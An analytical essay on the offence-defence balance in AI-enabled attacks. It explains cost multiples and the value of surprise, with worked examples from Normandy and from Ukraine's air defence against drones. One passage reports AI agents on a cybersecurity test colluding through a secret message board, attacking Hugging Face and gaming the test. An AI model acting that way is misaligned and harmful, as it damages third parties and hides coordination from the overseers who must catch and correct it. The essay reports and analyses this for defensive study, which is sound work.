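# The offence-defence balance in AI-enabled attacks, and what it means for centralised and decentralised AI

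## What the offence-defence balance is and how it is measured

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to carry out an attack compared with defending against it, for a given kind of attack, aim and pair of opponents. Scholars of international security developed the idea to study when one country can conquer another, and later writers extended it to cyberattacks. It matters for artificial intelligence because people disagree about who should have the technology, and in particular about whether the many defenders could hold off the few attackers if anyone could use powerful AI.

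In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that Fortune (2026) covered in August, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues that one person with a superintelligent hacking system could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had such a system, people would use it to harden every computer. He also expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers, and in some cases better models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had earlier described the idea to the journalist Billy Perrigo as "my good AI against your bad AI". Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that nobody would have one in a world of open-source AI.

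Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, are less hopeful than Zuckerberg. They think attackers often start with an advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination and planning than protecting everything. Both claims about the offence-defence balance could be right, each for a different kind of attack.

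An AI-enabled attack is one in which AI does a substantial part of the work, whether people direct it or the AI acts on its own. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* uses the term "rogue AI" for a powerful and dangerous AI that tries to carry out harmful goals, whether or not any human intended the outcome. Whether people direct the attack often matters little to the defender, because a hospital with locked records needs the same backups in either case. An AI acting on its own has no staff to pay, but it still needs computing power, access and time, so one can still ask how much of each an attack requires.

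AI is centralised when one or a few bodies hold the most capable systems and decide who may use them, and decentralised when many independent actors hold and run systems close to the best available. Most real arrangements fall somewhere between. Releasing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, makes AI more decentralised, but only if the model is close to the best available. A company can instead keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access, or admit approved users first and others later, as happened with GPT-4.

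Under Zuckerberg's own plan, billions of people would each have a personal agent, but Meta would provide it as a service, with free versions and an auction for extra computing power. Many people would then use AI without possessing it, and an argument for wide use doesn't automatically support wide possession.

### From armies to software

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) starts from the work of the political scientist Robert Jervis, who in 1978 described two ways in which attack can have an advantage over defence. Money spent on attack may achieve more than money spent on defence, or moving first may be an advantage. Most later writers concentrated on the comparison of spending.

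In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones, another scholar of international security, expressed the balance as a ratio of spending. If a state must invest 3 million dollars to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested 1 million in defence, the balance is 3:1. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (2001), he described how one might measure it. Each year the US Army would stage a battle at its training centre in the California desert. The defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on any conventional weapons at current prices. The attacking commander's budget would increase until the attackers won every time, or 70 or 90 percent of the time, as long as the threshold stayed the same from year to year. He suggested using a computer simulation if the Army needed the training ground for other purposes.

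Lynn-Jones compared the result to the Consumer Price Index, which is useful for following trends even though it tracks a basket of goods that most people don't regularly buy. He also noted that a battle between brigades might give a different number from a battle between divisions.

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance similarly, as the cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory, relative to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that Lynn-Jones's definition implies a fixed ratio, so if 3 million dollars of attack just overcomes 1 million of defence, then 6 million must just overcome 2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio can change as the defender spends more, because it depends on what the defender has actually deployed.

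Both definitions assume that the attacker wins if it spends enough and loses otherwise, so they ignore luck and partial success. This simplification is tolerable for conquest but works poorly for cyberattacks on a country's infrastructure, because these may only partly succeed.

The older literature also includes a theory that wars are more likely when conquest is easy, but the AI debate can mostly be conducted without it. Lynn-Jones reports that several critics tested versions of this theory against the outcomes of battles and the frequency of wars and concluded that it failed. Those results are evidence against using the balance to predict war, but they don't show that the cost of attack relative to defence is meaningless or the same for every kind of attack.

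### Contest success functions

Garfinkel and Dafoe replaced the fixed ratio with something more general, borrowed from the economics of conflict. A contest success function is a formula that gives the attacker's expected success from what the attacker and the defender each invest:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is the chosen measure of success. S could be a yes or no, the area of land captured, or the economic value of that land. E[S] is the average of S over many attempts, so it accounts for both luck and partial success.

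A and D also need a unit. Garfinkel and Dafoe list resources such as dollars, capabilities such as the number of armoured divisions, and how much of a sacrifice the spending is for each side. Sacrifice often matters most for strategy, but it is hard to measure, and most people use dollars instead. With AI, the choice of unit can change the answer. If better tools let an attacker make ten times as many attempts on the same budget, its investment is unchanged in dollars but ten times larger in attempts.

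Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that the attacker's chance of success equals its share of everything the two sides spend:

F(A, D) = A / (A + D)

Under this formula, an attacker with $1 million who faces a defender with $4 million succeeds one time in five. Real attacks may not follow the formula, but it is enough to show how Garfinkel and Dafoe's two measures work.

The ratio-for-success fixes a level of success, s, and compares the defender's spending with the cheapest attack that reaches it:

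ratio-for-success = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = s)

If the defender's budget D is 4 million dollars and the cheapest attack that reaches a success level s of 20 percent costs 1 million dollars, the ratio of budget to attack cost is 4. A higher ratio means an easier attack, because the attacker can reach the same success level with a smaller fraction of the defender's budget.

Success-from-a-ratio works the other way round. It fixes the ratio of spending, r, and gives the success that follows:

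success-from-a-ratio = F(D / r, D)

If both sides spend 4 million dollars, r is 1 and the attacker succeeds half the time. If the defender outspends the attacker nine to one, the attacker succeeds one time in ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe based this measure on Van Evera's (1998) proposal, in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, to look at the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources.

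### The cost multiple, and which way up to write it

A defender usually wants to know how much protection is enough, given what the attacker can spend. The cost multiple is the defender's spending divided by the attacker's when the defender spends just enough to hold the attacker's expected success to a chosen level. A multiple above 1 means the defender must spend more than the attacker.

The cost multiple is the ratio-for-success with s set to the level of attacker success that the defender will tolerate. In the example, a defender who faces a 1 million dollar attacker and will accept a 20 percent chance of a breach needs 4 million dollars, so the cost multiple is 4. Calculating from the defender's budget gives the same result, because the cheapest attack that succeeds 20 percent of the time against a 4 million dollar defence costs 1 million dollars. The two calculations agree as long as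 more spending on attack always raises the attacker's expected success and more spending on defence always lowers it. If some attacks succeed however much the defender spends, a defender with a low enough tolerance for breaches has no finite cost multiple.

The cost multiple depends heavily on how much risk of a breach the defender will tolerate. Under the same toy formula, the multiple is 1 for a defender who accepts a 50 percent chance of a breach and 99 for one who accepts only a 1 percent chance, even though the weapons and opponents are the same. Saying that attack is cheaper than defence therefore means almost nothing unless the level of success is specified.

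Authors also write the ratio in opposite directions. Lynn-Jones divides the attacker's spending by the defender's, so his 3:1 describes a strong defence. He conceded in 2001 that "defense-offense balance" would be the more precise name. Glaser and Kaufmann write the ratio the same way. Garfinkel and Dafoe invert it so that a higher number means a greater advantage for the attacker, which turns Lynn-Jones's 3:1 into 1:3. From here on, every ratio is the defender's spending divided by the attacker's, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe.

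Describing the balance in words can mislead readers as easily as expressing it as a fraction. Van Evera calls a situation "offense dominant" when conquest is easier than usual, though he holds that conquering is almost never easier than defending. Someone who hasn't read his footnote will probably take the phrase to mean, wrongly, that attackers need less than defenders.

### Why there is no single balance

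By 2001 Lynn-Jones was urging scholars to stop trying to define "the" offence-defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise prefer to speak of "an" offence-defence balance, relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors.

The offence-defence balance depends on the attacker's objective. Lynn-Jones reports that most offence-defence theorists think nuclear weapons shifted the balance heavily towards defence, because a state that conquers a nuclear power is likely to be destroyed itself. This reasoning assumes that the attacker wants conquest. If the attacker wants to wreck a city and doesn't care what happens afterwards, the same weapons make the attack easy and the defence close to hopeless. Similarly, someone who wants to steal from a company faces a different balance from someone who wants to ruin it. Corsi and colleagues make the related point that a single AI system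 can favour offence in one area of application and defence in another.

The balance also depends on who the opponents are and whom the analyst counts among them. Van Evera included geography, alliances and the popularity of governments in the balance. Critics replied that including so many factors made the claim that easy conquest leads to war nearly true by definition. The AI dispute has a similar problem. Zuckerberg counts law enforcement and the military among the defenders, and Corsi and colleagues treat society as a whole as the party at risk. Counted this way, D is enormous. For the person in charge of a small hospital's computers, D is mainly what the hospital spends. Neither calculation is mistaken, but the same attack may look well covered in the first and badly covered in the second.

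The balance also depends on how much the two sides have already invested. In the toy formula, if the defender must pay 5 million dollars for staff and monitoring before any protection begins, it needs 9 million to hold a 1 million dollar attacker to a 20 percent chance, a cost multiple of 9. Against a 10 million dollar attacker it needs 45 million, a multiple of 4.5, and against a 100 million dollar attacker it needs 405 million, a multiple of just over 4. The multiple falls even though the technology stays the same. In real conflicts, the effect can change direction as investment grows. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and of the search for software flaws, growth in both sides' investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

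### First strikes, motives and actual budgets

First-strike advantage is what a side gains by attacking before its opponent does, which is different from attack being cheaper than defence. Jervis treated the two together, but Glaser and Kaufmann argued for separating them, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agreed.

First-strike advantage and the offence-defence balance interact, as Van Evera shows with a small calculation. Suppose a surprise strike turns a two-to-one disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one advantage. The strike gains the attacker little if conquest takes three times the opponent's forces, but decides the war if it takes only one and a half times. However, a first-strike advantage only arises between parties who might each attack the other. A hospital will not attack an extortion gang, so neither has a reason to rush to strike first, but the cost of attack relative to defence still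 matters a great deal to the hospital.

The number of people who want to attack is separate from the offence-defence balance. Zuckerberg observes that bad actors have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a significant issue, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. If he is right, that is reassuring about motives, but an attack could still be cheap to carry out and very expensive to stop. The balance can also affect motives, because, as Van Evera argues about states, aggression is more tempting when it costs less and succeeds more often.

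A balance that favours defence doesn't protect anyone who doesn't pay for defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls it trivial that the attacker will have the advantage if it invests something and the defender invests nothing. This still applies to any organisation that could afford adequate security but hasn't bought it.

Defenders who do pay may find that the attacker's budget changes in response. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker's investment in AI as having two effects. It directly makes breaches more likely, and it weakens the defender's existing defences. The more defence there is to weaken, the more the attacker gains from buying additional AI. A cost multiple treats the attacker's spending as fixed, so a defender who bases its budget on last year's attacks could meet the target and still spend too little.

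## Surprise: choosing the time, place and method of attack

An attacker usually chooses the time, place and method of its attack in secret, which gives it the advantage of surprise. Even a defender who knew the attacker's budget exactly would still have to decide when, where and on what to spend its own. The Strategy Bridge's *Surprise and Shock in Warfare* (2020) attributes military surprise to either a lack of advance warning or the defender's failure to respond to a warning quickly and effectively. A warning that comes too late to act on is therefore of very little use, which matters a great deal if AI makes attacks faster.

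### Time, place and method

An attacker who hides the time of an attack prevents the defender from being ready for it. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* (2017), a paper on long and stealthy intrusions into company networks, describes how the intruder can act at night or in the busiest hour of the day, while the security officer has to work in time slots that don't disturb the business. Keeping one person at a screen round the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time staff, while the attack may take one evening.

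AI probably helps attackers least with timing, because software can keep watch all night as easily as it can attack. Bianco (2022), then a security strategist at the software company Splunk, conceded in his talk *Five Lies & a Truth* that it is "kind of true" that defenders must always be on duty, but argued that automation removes the worst of the problem.

If the attacker hides where it will strike, the defender can't concentrate its forces there. In computing, the target might be a forgotten server or an employee's laptop. APNIC's *Defenders have to be right 100% of the time* (2019) points out that defenders choose how to configure their own systems, so they can remove some of the points or methods through which someone could attack them (the attack surface). But many organisations have given up keeping a list of their machines, and they can't protect a machine they don't know they have.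 AI helps here mainly by letting the attacker hit many places at once.

Defenders' past experience is less useful against a new method, since much security software works by recognising attacks that someone has seen before. Most attackers still reuse known methods. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2021), which draws on two million attack signatures, found that attackers who target the internet at large update their tools slowly and pick the easiest additions. Developing a new attack is only worth the work if they expect to gain more from it than from their old ones. If AI does most of that work, attackers have much less reason to wait, and I expect them to surprise defenders with new methods more often.

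An attacker can also prepare a new method with little risk of being noticed. Someone looking for a zero-day, a software flaw that the attacker knows of and the defender does not, can often study a copy of the program on a private computer, where the defender cannot see the work. Armies find it harder to hide their preparations. An article on the war in Ukraine in War on the Rocks, a military affairs magazine, observed that an offensive needs massed forces, but that massing them makes them easier to find and hit, so surprise is difficult mainly for the attacking side.

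### The ground-invasion model

Garfinkel and Dafoe built a simple model of an invasion that lets us calculate how much a defender loses by not knowing where the attacker will strike. The attacker wants to get as large a force as possible across a defended border, which it can attack at N points, and the defender wants to keep that force small. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than B times the defender's force there, because advancing troops are more exposed than troops behind cover. Neither side can usefully place a force larger than M at any one point, because soldiers and vehicles packed too tightly get in each other's way and are easier targets for artillery.

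The defender can't tell where the attack will come, so its best plan is to spread its forces evenly. If it left one point thinner than the rest, the attacker could gain by going there. The attacker does the opposite and fills as many points as it can to the maximum. The expected size of the force that gets through is then

E[S] = sum over all N points of max{0, aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N)}

where D is the defender's total force and aᵢ is the attacking force at point i. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the formula with ten points, a required advantage of 2:1, and units in which the maximum at any point is 1.

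An attacker has a total force of 1 and can concentrate all of it on any one of ten points. A defender who knows which point will be attacked needs a force of 0.5 there to stop the attack completely. A defender who doesn't know needs 0.5 at every point, or 5 in all. The ratio of defending to attacking force therefore rises from 0.5 to 5. The weapons, the soldiers and the advantage of fighting from behind cover are the same in both cases.

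If the defender's force is too small, part of the attacking force breaks through. Against this attacker, a defender with a force D of no more than 5 lets through a fraction 1 − D/5 of the attacking force. If the two sides have equal forces (D = 1) and the defender has no warning, 80% of the attacking force gets through. With warning, the same defender could stop the attack and have half its troops left over.

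More generally, suppose an attacker can concentrate its whole force on any one of N plausible targets, and the defender has a local advantage of B. An adequate defence costs 1/B times as much as the attack with warning, and N/B times as much without it. Without warning, attack is therefore cheaper than adequate defence whenever N is larger than B. Under the old military rule of thumb that an attacker needs a 3:1 advantage to break through, B is 3, so defending ten targets without warning would still cost about 3.3 times as much as attacking.

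Partial information also helps the defender. If scouts narrow ten possible points of attack to two, the resources the defender needs fall from 5 to 1. Permanently closing five of the ten points reduces them to 2.5, which is the reasoning behind APNIC's advice to reduce the attack surface.

Surprise about the place of attack is less useful to a very large attacker. An attacker with a force of 10 can attack all ten points at once, so the defender needs a force of 5 with or without warning, and the multiple is 0.5. These figures measure force, though, and AI may change what a unit of force costs. If AI let an attacker mount ten attacks for the former price of one while the defender's prices stayed the same, the multiple in money would be 5 again, even if the defender knew exactly what was coming. Many cheap attacks at once can therefore have the same effect as secrecy. If the defender's costs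 also fell tenfold, the multiple would return to 0.5.

Several of the assumptions favour one side or the other. For example, all points are assumed to be equally easy to defend, and no reinforcements arrive during the battle. A defender who could move troops fast enough might keep most of them in reserve and need much less than 5. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered reinforcements and more realistic losses in an appendix, and concluded that these would change the exact numbers but not the basic mechanism.

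### Normandy

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Allied landing in Normandy in 1944. The Allies kept the Germans uncertain about where they would land, partly through a long disinformation campaign, so the German army had to spread out over several plausible sites. The Allies then far outnumbered the Germans where they landed. Even so, they took several times more casualties than the defenders because landing from the sea is so difficult. They also ran into the limit on how many forces can be concentrated in one place, with congestion on Sword Beach in particular.

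Besides creating uncertainty, the disinformation was meant to strengthen the German belief that the invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais, where the German defences were strongest. This was an aim of Operation Fortitude South, according to English Heritage, the charity that looks after many of England's historic sites. The Allies put dummy landing craft in the estuaries and harbours of south-east England. They also wanted the Germans to mistake the Normandy landing for a diversion, so that troops near Calais would stay there.

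A deceived defender can do worse than an ignorant one. In the model, a defender who spreads a force of 3 evenly reduces the breakthrough from 1 to 0.4, but one who puts all 3 at the wrong point lets the whole attacking force through. The figure of 5 for an unwarned defender therefore assumes that the defender knows it can't tell where the attack will come. Fortitude South also worked against the defender's main remedy for surprise, sending reinforcements once the attack has begun. An attacker with AI could try something similar by running many low-effort fake intrusions alongside a real one to keep the security team busy elsewhere.

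### The attacker's dilemma

Bejtlich (2009) argues in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* that an intruder leaves many traces and the defender needs to detect only one of them to start responding. Discovery also becomes more likely as the intrusion spreads to more machines. This reverses the common saying in security that a defender must be right every time while an attacker needs to be right only once. Bianco, who later called Bejtlich's idea the attacker's dilemma, objects that the saying describes only the moment of entry, whereas the attacker has to evade detection at each stage of an attack.

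He gives the same answer to surprise of method. An unknown flaw may get the attacker into the network, but the attacker still has to act once inside, for example by looking for valuable files and copying them. Defenders can learn to recognise that behaviour even if they have never seen the flaw.

Each additional stage in an attack gives the defender another chance to notice it. Suppose an attack has ten stages and the defender has a 20 percent chance of noticing it at each, independently of the others. The attacker gets through all ten unnoticed with a probability of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. With the same chance of detection per stage, a single-stage attack goes unnoticed 80 percent of the time.

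That calculation depends heavily on each stage having an independent chance of being detected. If an intruder has stolen an administrator's password and all its actions look like routine maintenance, a defender who misses the first stage will probably miss the other nine. Bejtlich himself says that detection depends on how much the security team can see, which the team often can't control because it doesn't own the computers.

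Noticing an attack once is also harder than it sounds, because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (2012) give an example from the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson. A network with one security officer produces a million log records a day. One or two intrusions happen each day, and each touches about ten records, so at most about 20 records matter. If a detector catches all 20 but also flags 1 percent of the innocent records, the officer gets about 10,000 false alarms a day, and only one alarm in 500 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only one innocent record in 50,000. AI that can investigate thousands of alarms would greatly help this officer, and this may be one of the better things AI does for defenders.

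Defenders can also use surprise by setting up honeypots, decoy machines that look valuable but have no real use. Since nobody has a legitimate reason to touch a honeypot, an alarm from one is much more likely to be real than an alarm from an ordinary server. If half the machines on a large network were decoys and an intruder couldn't tell them apart, the intruder would have only about a one in eight chance of making three random moves without touching a decoy. Bianco says that nothing counts as cheating for defenders, who may lie about their systems as much as they like. This reverses the problem in the invasion model, because the intruder doesn't know which points the defender is watching.

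People who think attackers have the advantage can agree with much of this. *Core Collapse*, a mathematical essay on AI security from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, says attackers are ahead, but its main advice is to build stronger barriers inside systems to make attacks more complicated. Its probabilities are illustrative, like the 20 percent above, so neither calculation can show who is ahead in practice.

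### Attackers who fear discovery

The risk of detection can also deter an attack. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a 2007 cryptography paper, Aumann and Lindell studied parties who don't trust each other but want to compute something together from their private data. They introduced the covert adversary, who will cheat if it can get away with it but doesn't want to be caught. They had in mind companies, politicians and diplomats who can't risk the embarrassment.

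Their security guarantee is that honest parties will detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε, called the deterrence factor. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two encrypted copies of the computation, and the other opens one at random to check it. If one copy is rigged, the check finds it half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. In its weakest version, the basic protocol takes only about twice the work of one that assumes everybody follows the rules, and far less work than protocols that prevent cheating altogether.

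Whether ε is high enough depends on what is at stake for the cheater. Suppose it gains G if nobody notices and loses L if somebody does. Cheating then pays, on average, when

(1 − ε) × G > ε × L

At ε = 1/2, a loss slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter cheating, and at ε = 9/10, a little over one ninth of the gain is enough. *Calling Out Cheaters*, a follow-up paper, raises the loss, L, instead. Its protocol gives the honest party a certificate that proves the cheating to outsiders, such as a judge, and cannot be forged to frame someone innocent. The paper suggests that fear of public humiliation or legal trouble would make even a small ε sufficient, though this is an unproven judgement about people.

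Aumann and Lindell acknowledge that, under their guarantee, an adversary who decides to cheat may still succeed and learn the others' secrets. This is tolerable if the secret is a company's bid in an auction, but much less so if success means many deaths. Deterrence also needs an attacker with something to lose. A terrorist who expects to die has very little, and so might an AI with copies running elsewhere, since it would lose almost nothing if one copy were shut down. For such attackers, L is close to zero, and only near-certain detection would make an attack not worth attempting. Even then, the detection itself would have to stop the attack, because the penalty would not deter them.

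### Whether there is time to respond

According to Securosis, a security research firm, the "once is enough" saying is true if getting in once is all the attacker cares about. A thief who must find the vault, open it and carry the money out can fail at any step. An attacker who does all the harm in one step, and can't be made to undo it, gives the defender nothing to detect until it is too late. A pathogen released without warning comes close to this, since the first visible sign may be sick people.

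In *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), a post on his TaoSecurity blog, Bejtlich accepted that intruders are harder to detect when they stay for less time and take less data, but added that both are good for the defence. That is right for espionage, where an intruder who leaves early steals less. In sabotage, however, a short stay may do as much damage as a long one, because deleting a hospital's records can take minutes.

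The attacker's dilemma is strongest when an attack needs long preparation, many participants and many steps that the defender can observe, and the defender still has time to act after the first alarm. Surprise helps the attacker most when the defender cannot see the preparation and the harmful step is quick and irreversible. Many real attacks have some of both, with months of invisible preparation followed by several days inside the target's network.

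AI could speed up an attack without changing its steps. Suppose an intruder needs ten days to get from entry to destroying the backups. If the defenders notice after six days and take two days to shut the intruder out, they finish with two days to spare. Now suppose an AI takes the same steps in ten hours and the defenders notice after six. They had as many chances to detect the attack and detected it at the same stage, but a two-day response would end almost two days after the backups were destroyed. Detecting it earlier wouldn't help much if the response still took two days. To save the backups, they would have to respond within four hours of noticing, which probably means letting software cut off machines without waiting for a person to approve it.

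AI may also replace people who could give an attack away. If a plot needs twenty people and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. If AI does the work of nineteen of them, the chance falls to 5 percent. This assumes that the AI systems don't report the plot. Some might also refuse to take part.

An incident in July 2026 shows that attacking in large numbers no longer requires human accomplices. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test found each other through a secret message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents also acted quickly, working out a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood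 Research, an AI safety organisation that helped investigate.

The agents left a large written record, which investigators could read afterwards. AI agents that have to coordinate may leave as many traces as the same number of people would, perhaps more, but someone has to see those traces in time. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for signs of an attack while it is being prepared. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware, the agents' messages stay on that hardware, and the target may not be able to notice anything until the agents reach its network.

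## The cost multiple: why defenders may have to spend more than attackers

Even a defender who knew exactly when and where an attack would come might have to spend more than the attacker. Surprise adds to the cost, because an unwarned defender has to guard every place the attacker might choose.

One reason defenders may have to spend more than attackers is that they must keep their defences running for as long as an attack could come. If a $1 million attack comes once in five years and the defence costs $1 million a year to run, the defender spends $5 million against the attacker's $1 million, a cost multiple of 5. Attackers can also make it harder for defenders to stay ready. *Ukraine's Air Defenses*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes how Russia moved from raids mostly at night to raids around the clock.

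A unit of defence may also cost more than a unit of attack. A missile aimed at a building has a stationary target, but an interceptor has to hit the missile in flight, so it needs exceptional speed, range and guidance. *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, from the think tank CSIS, used 2024 budget documents to estimate that American defensive missiles cost roughly twice as much as offensive ones.

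Defences must also avoid damaging what they protect. An interceptor can hit a friendly aircraft, and a security update can disable the computers it was meant to protect. Defenders have to pay for tests, approvals and backups to guard against such mistakes, while attackers mostly don't.

### Several interceptors for each missile

Defences fail some of the time, so a defender may need several tries at each attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe show the effect with a model of missiles fired at a warship, which they take from the military analysts Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress:

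E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles and D is the number of interceptors. The ship divides its interceptors equally among the missiles, so each missile faces D/A of them. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, so a missile survives one interceptor with probability 1 − P and all of them with probability (1 − P)^(D/A). A missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q.

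Suppose every surviving missile hits (Q = 1), interceptors work half the time (P = 0.5), and the captain will accept at most one expected hit. Against ten missiles, firing three interceptors at each would leave 1.25 expected hits, so the ship needs four per missile. Against 100 missiles, it needs seven per missile.

| Attacking missiles | Interceptors per missile | Interceptors in total | Expected hits |
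|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 7 | 700 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.98 |

The captain needs more interceptors per missile as the attack grows because the limit stays at one hit. A defender who could accept one missile in ten getting through would need four interceptors per missile, whatever the size of the attack.

The separate sources of extra cost multiply. If stopping ten missiles takes 40 interceptors, and each interceptor costs twice as much as a missile, the cost multiple is 8. If the attacker could target any of five ships, too far apart to help each other, every ship would need its own 40 interceptors and the multiple would be 40.

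More reliable interceptors and time for a second shot both reduce the number needed. With interceptors that work 80 percent of the time, the ship needs three per missile against 100 missiles, down from seven. Time for a second shot helps even more. In the model, the ship commits all its interceptors in advance. If the crew can instead fire one, see whether it hit, and fire again only after a miss, up to seven times per missile, the expected number of hits on the ship is the same 0.78, but the ship uses only about 200 interceptors on average instead of 700. If the missiles are too fast for a second shot, the ship needs all 700 again, so an attacker can more than triple the defender's cost through speed alone.

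The model also treats each miss as independent of the others. If the attacker jams the ship's radar, all seven interceptors may miss for the same reason, and buying an eighth won't help much.

### What drones and interceptors cost in Ukraine

Prices from the war in Ukraine show how much more defence can cost than attack. Russia's standard long-range attack drone is the Shahed, a propeller-driven Iranian design that Russia now builds itself as the Geran. According to C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026), a Shahed costs as little as $35,000 to make. An interceptor missile for the American Patriot system costs over $3 million, and one for the smaller NASAMS system costs slightly over $1 million.

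The newest Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, costs about $5.3 million according to Trevithick (2026), *'Cheap' Patriot Interceptor Costing Under $1 Million Now Being Sought By Army*, which takes the figure from the US Army's proposed 2027 budget. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Seeks 2798 Patriot PAC-3 MSE Interceptors* reports a request under the same budget for $12.2 billion to buy 2,798 of them, or about $4.4 million each. One PAC-3 MSE therefore costs roughly 85 to 150 times as much as one Shahed drone.

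This comparison of one interceptor with one target, called the cost-exchange ratio, doesn't account for how many interceptors the defender fires at each target. Suppose Russia sends 100 Shaheds, worth $3.5 million in total, and each Patriot interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target. To reduce the expected number of drones that get through to one, the defender would have to fire two interceptors at each drone, or 200 in all. At $4.4 million each, they would cost $880 million, a cost multiple of about 250.

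Ukraine reduced the multiple by building interceptor drones, which are small, fast aircraft that a pilot on the ground steers into a Shahed or blows up beside it. They cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy put their average success rate at over 60 percent. At 60 percent, a defender in the model needs six interceptors per Shahed against a raid of 100. At $5,000 each, those 600 interceptors cost $3 million, so the multiple is just under 0.9.

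Combat records show a lower success rate. C4ISRNET reports that in February 2026 interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or about one for every four sorties. The 60 percent figure may count only flights that reached a target, and many of these sorties may not have. Even if every sortie used up an interceptor, each success would have cost between $12,600 and $21,000, which is less than the price of a Shahed. These figures exclude radar, pilots and crews, and some of the Russian drones destroyed were probably cheaper than a Shahed.

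The new defence worked. About 8 percent of Russian drones reached their targets in March, according to CEPA, down from almost 19 percent in some months of the previous autumn. Interceptions also raise Russia's cost per target struck, which CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* put at roughly $350,000, ten times the price of a single Shahed.

Russia has tried to push the defender's costs back up. About a third of the drones in its mass attacks are now decoys made of foam and plywood. If a defender can't tell decoys from real drones, adding 50 decoys to 100 real drones means it must shoot at 150 targets instead of 100.

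Speed has been a bigger problem. An interceptor drone can be cheap because an ordinary Shahed flies at only about 185 kilometres per hour. Russia's jet-powered versions cruise at 450 to 500 and can reach 650 near the target, according to the Ukrainian member of parliament Serhiy Rakhmanin in NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026). An interceptor that could catch them would need a jet engine and a guidance system. Rakhmanin said cheap versions exist for $15,000 to $20,000, but ones good enough for the job cost $45,000 to $100,000, and he worried that the interceptor would cost more than its target.

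Russia launched about 180 jet drones in all of 2025, and 2,730 in September 2026 alone. Ukraine was then stopping 57 percent of them, often with fighter aircraft and expensive missiles. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*, reports that bringing one down costs from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon. The jet engines that give the drones their speed also make them more expensive for Russia, according to *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences* from RUSI, a London defence institute.

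Ukraine's air defences have since partly recovered. A third of the jet drones got through in October (Katola, 2026, *From laser to F-16 cannon*), but in one week in late November Ukraine shot down 77 percent of them and neutralised 91 percent of the other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) shows the same back-and-forth in the year's launch figures. Interceptor drones gained the advantage in spring, but the gap between launches and interceptions widened again from June, so a cost multiple measured in March was out of date by July.

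### What AI guidance does for each side

Better guidance can help the attacker's drones hit their targets and help the defender's interceptors hit the drones. In the missile model, the attacker's accuracy, Q, enters the formula only once. If AI doubles Q from 0.5 to 1, a defender whose interceptors each have a 50% chance of hitting (P = 0.5) can cancel the gain with one more interceptor per missile. P counts again for every interceptor fired at a missile, which is why raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 saves so many interceptors.

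An attacker would gain more from AI that helps its missiles dodge interceptors. If evasion reduced P from 0.5 to 0.3, the defender would need 13 interceptors per missile instead of seven against a salvo of 100.

AI was still doing little for defenders in March 2026. A Ukrainian drone commander known as Phoenix told C4ISRNET that his pilots mostly flew by hand because the AI features sometimes didn't work. In June, Ukraine's defence minister announced that a company had tested an interceptor drone in combat that automates 95 percent of the interception. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones* puts its price at about $3,500, no more than an ordinary interceptor drone. If software like this proves reliable, it could save money on pilots, whose wages and training aren't included in the drone's price.

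Russia has also added AI to its drones. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes cameras with built-in computer vision, alongside radio links that let an operator watch live video and redirect the drone in flight. A variant of the newer Geran-4 uses machine vision for targeting, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*.

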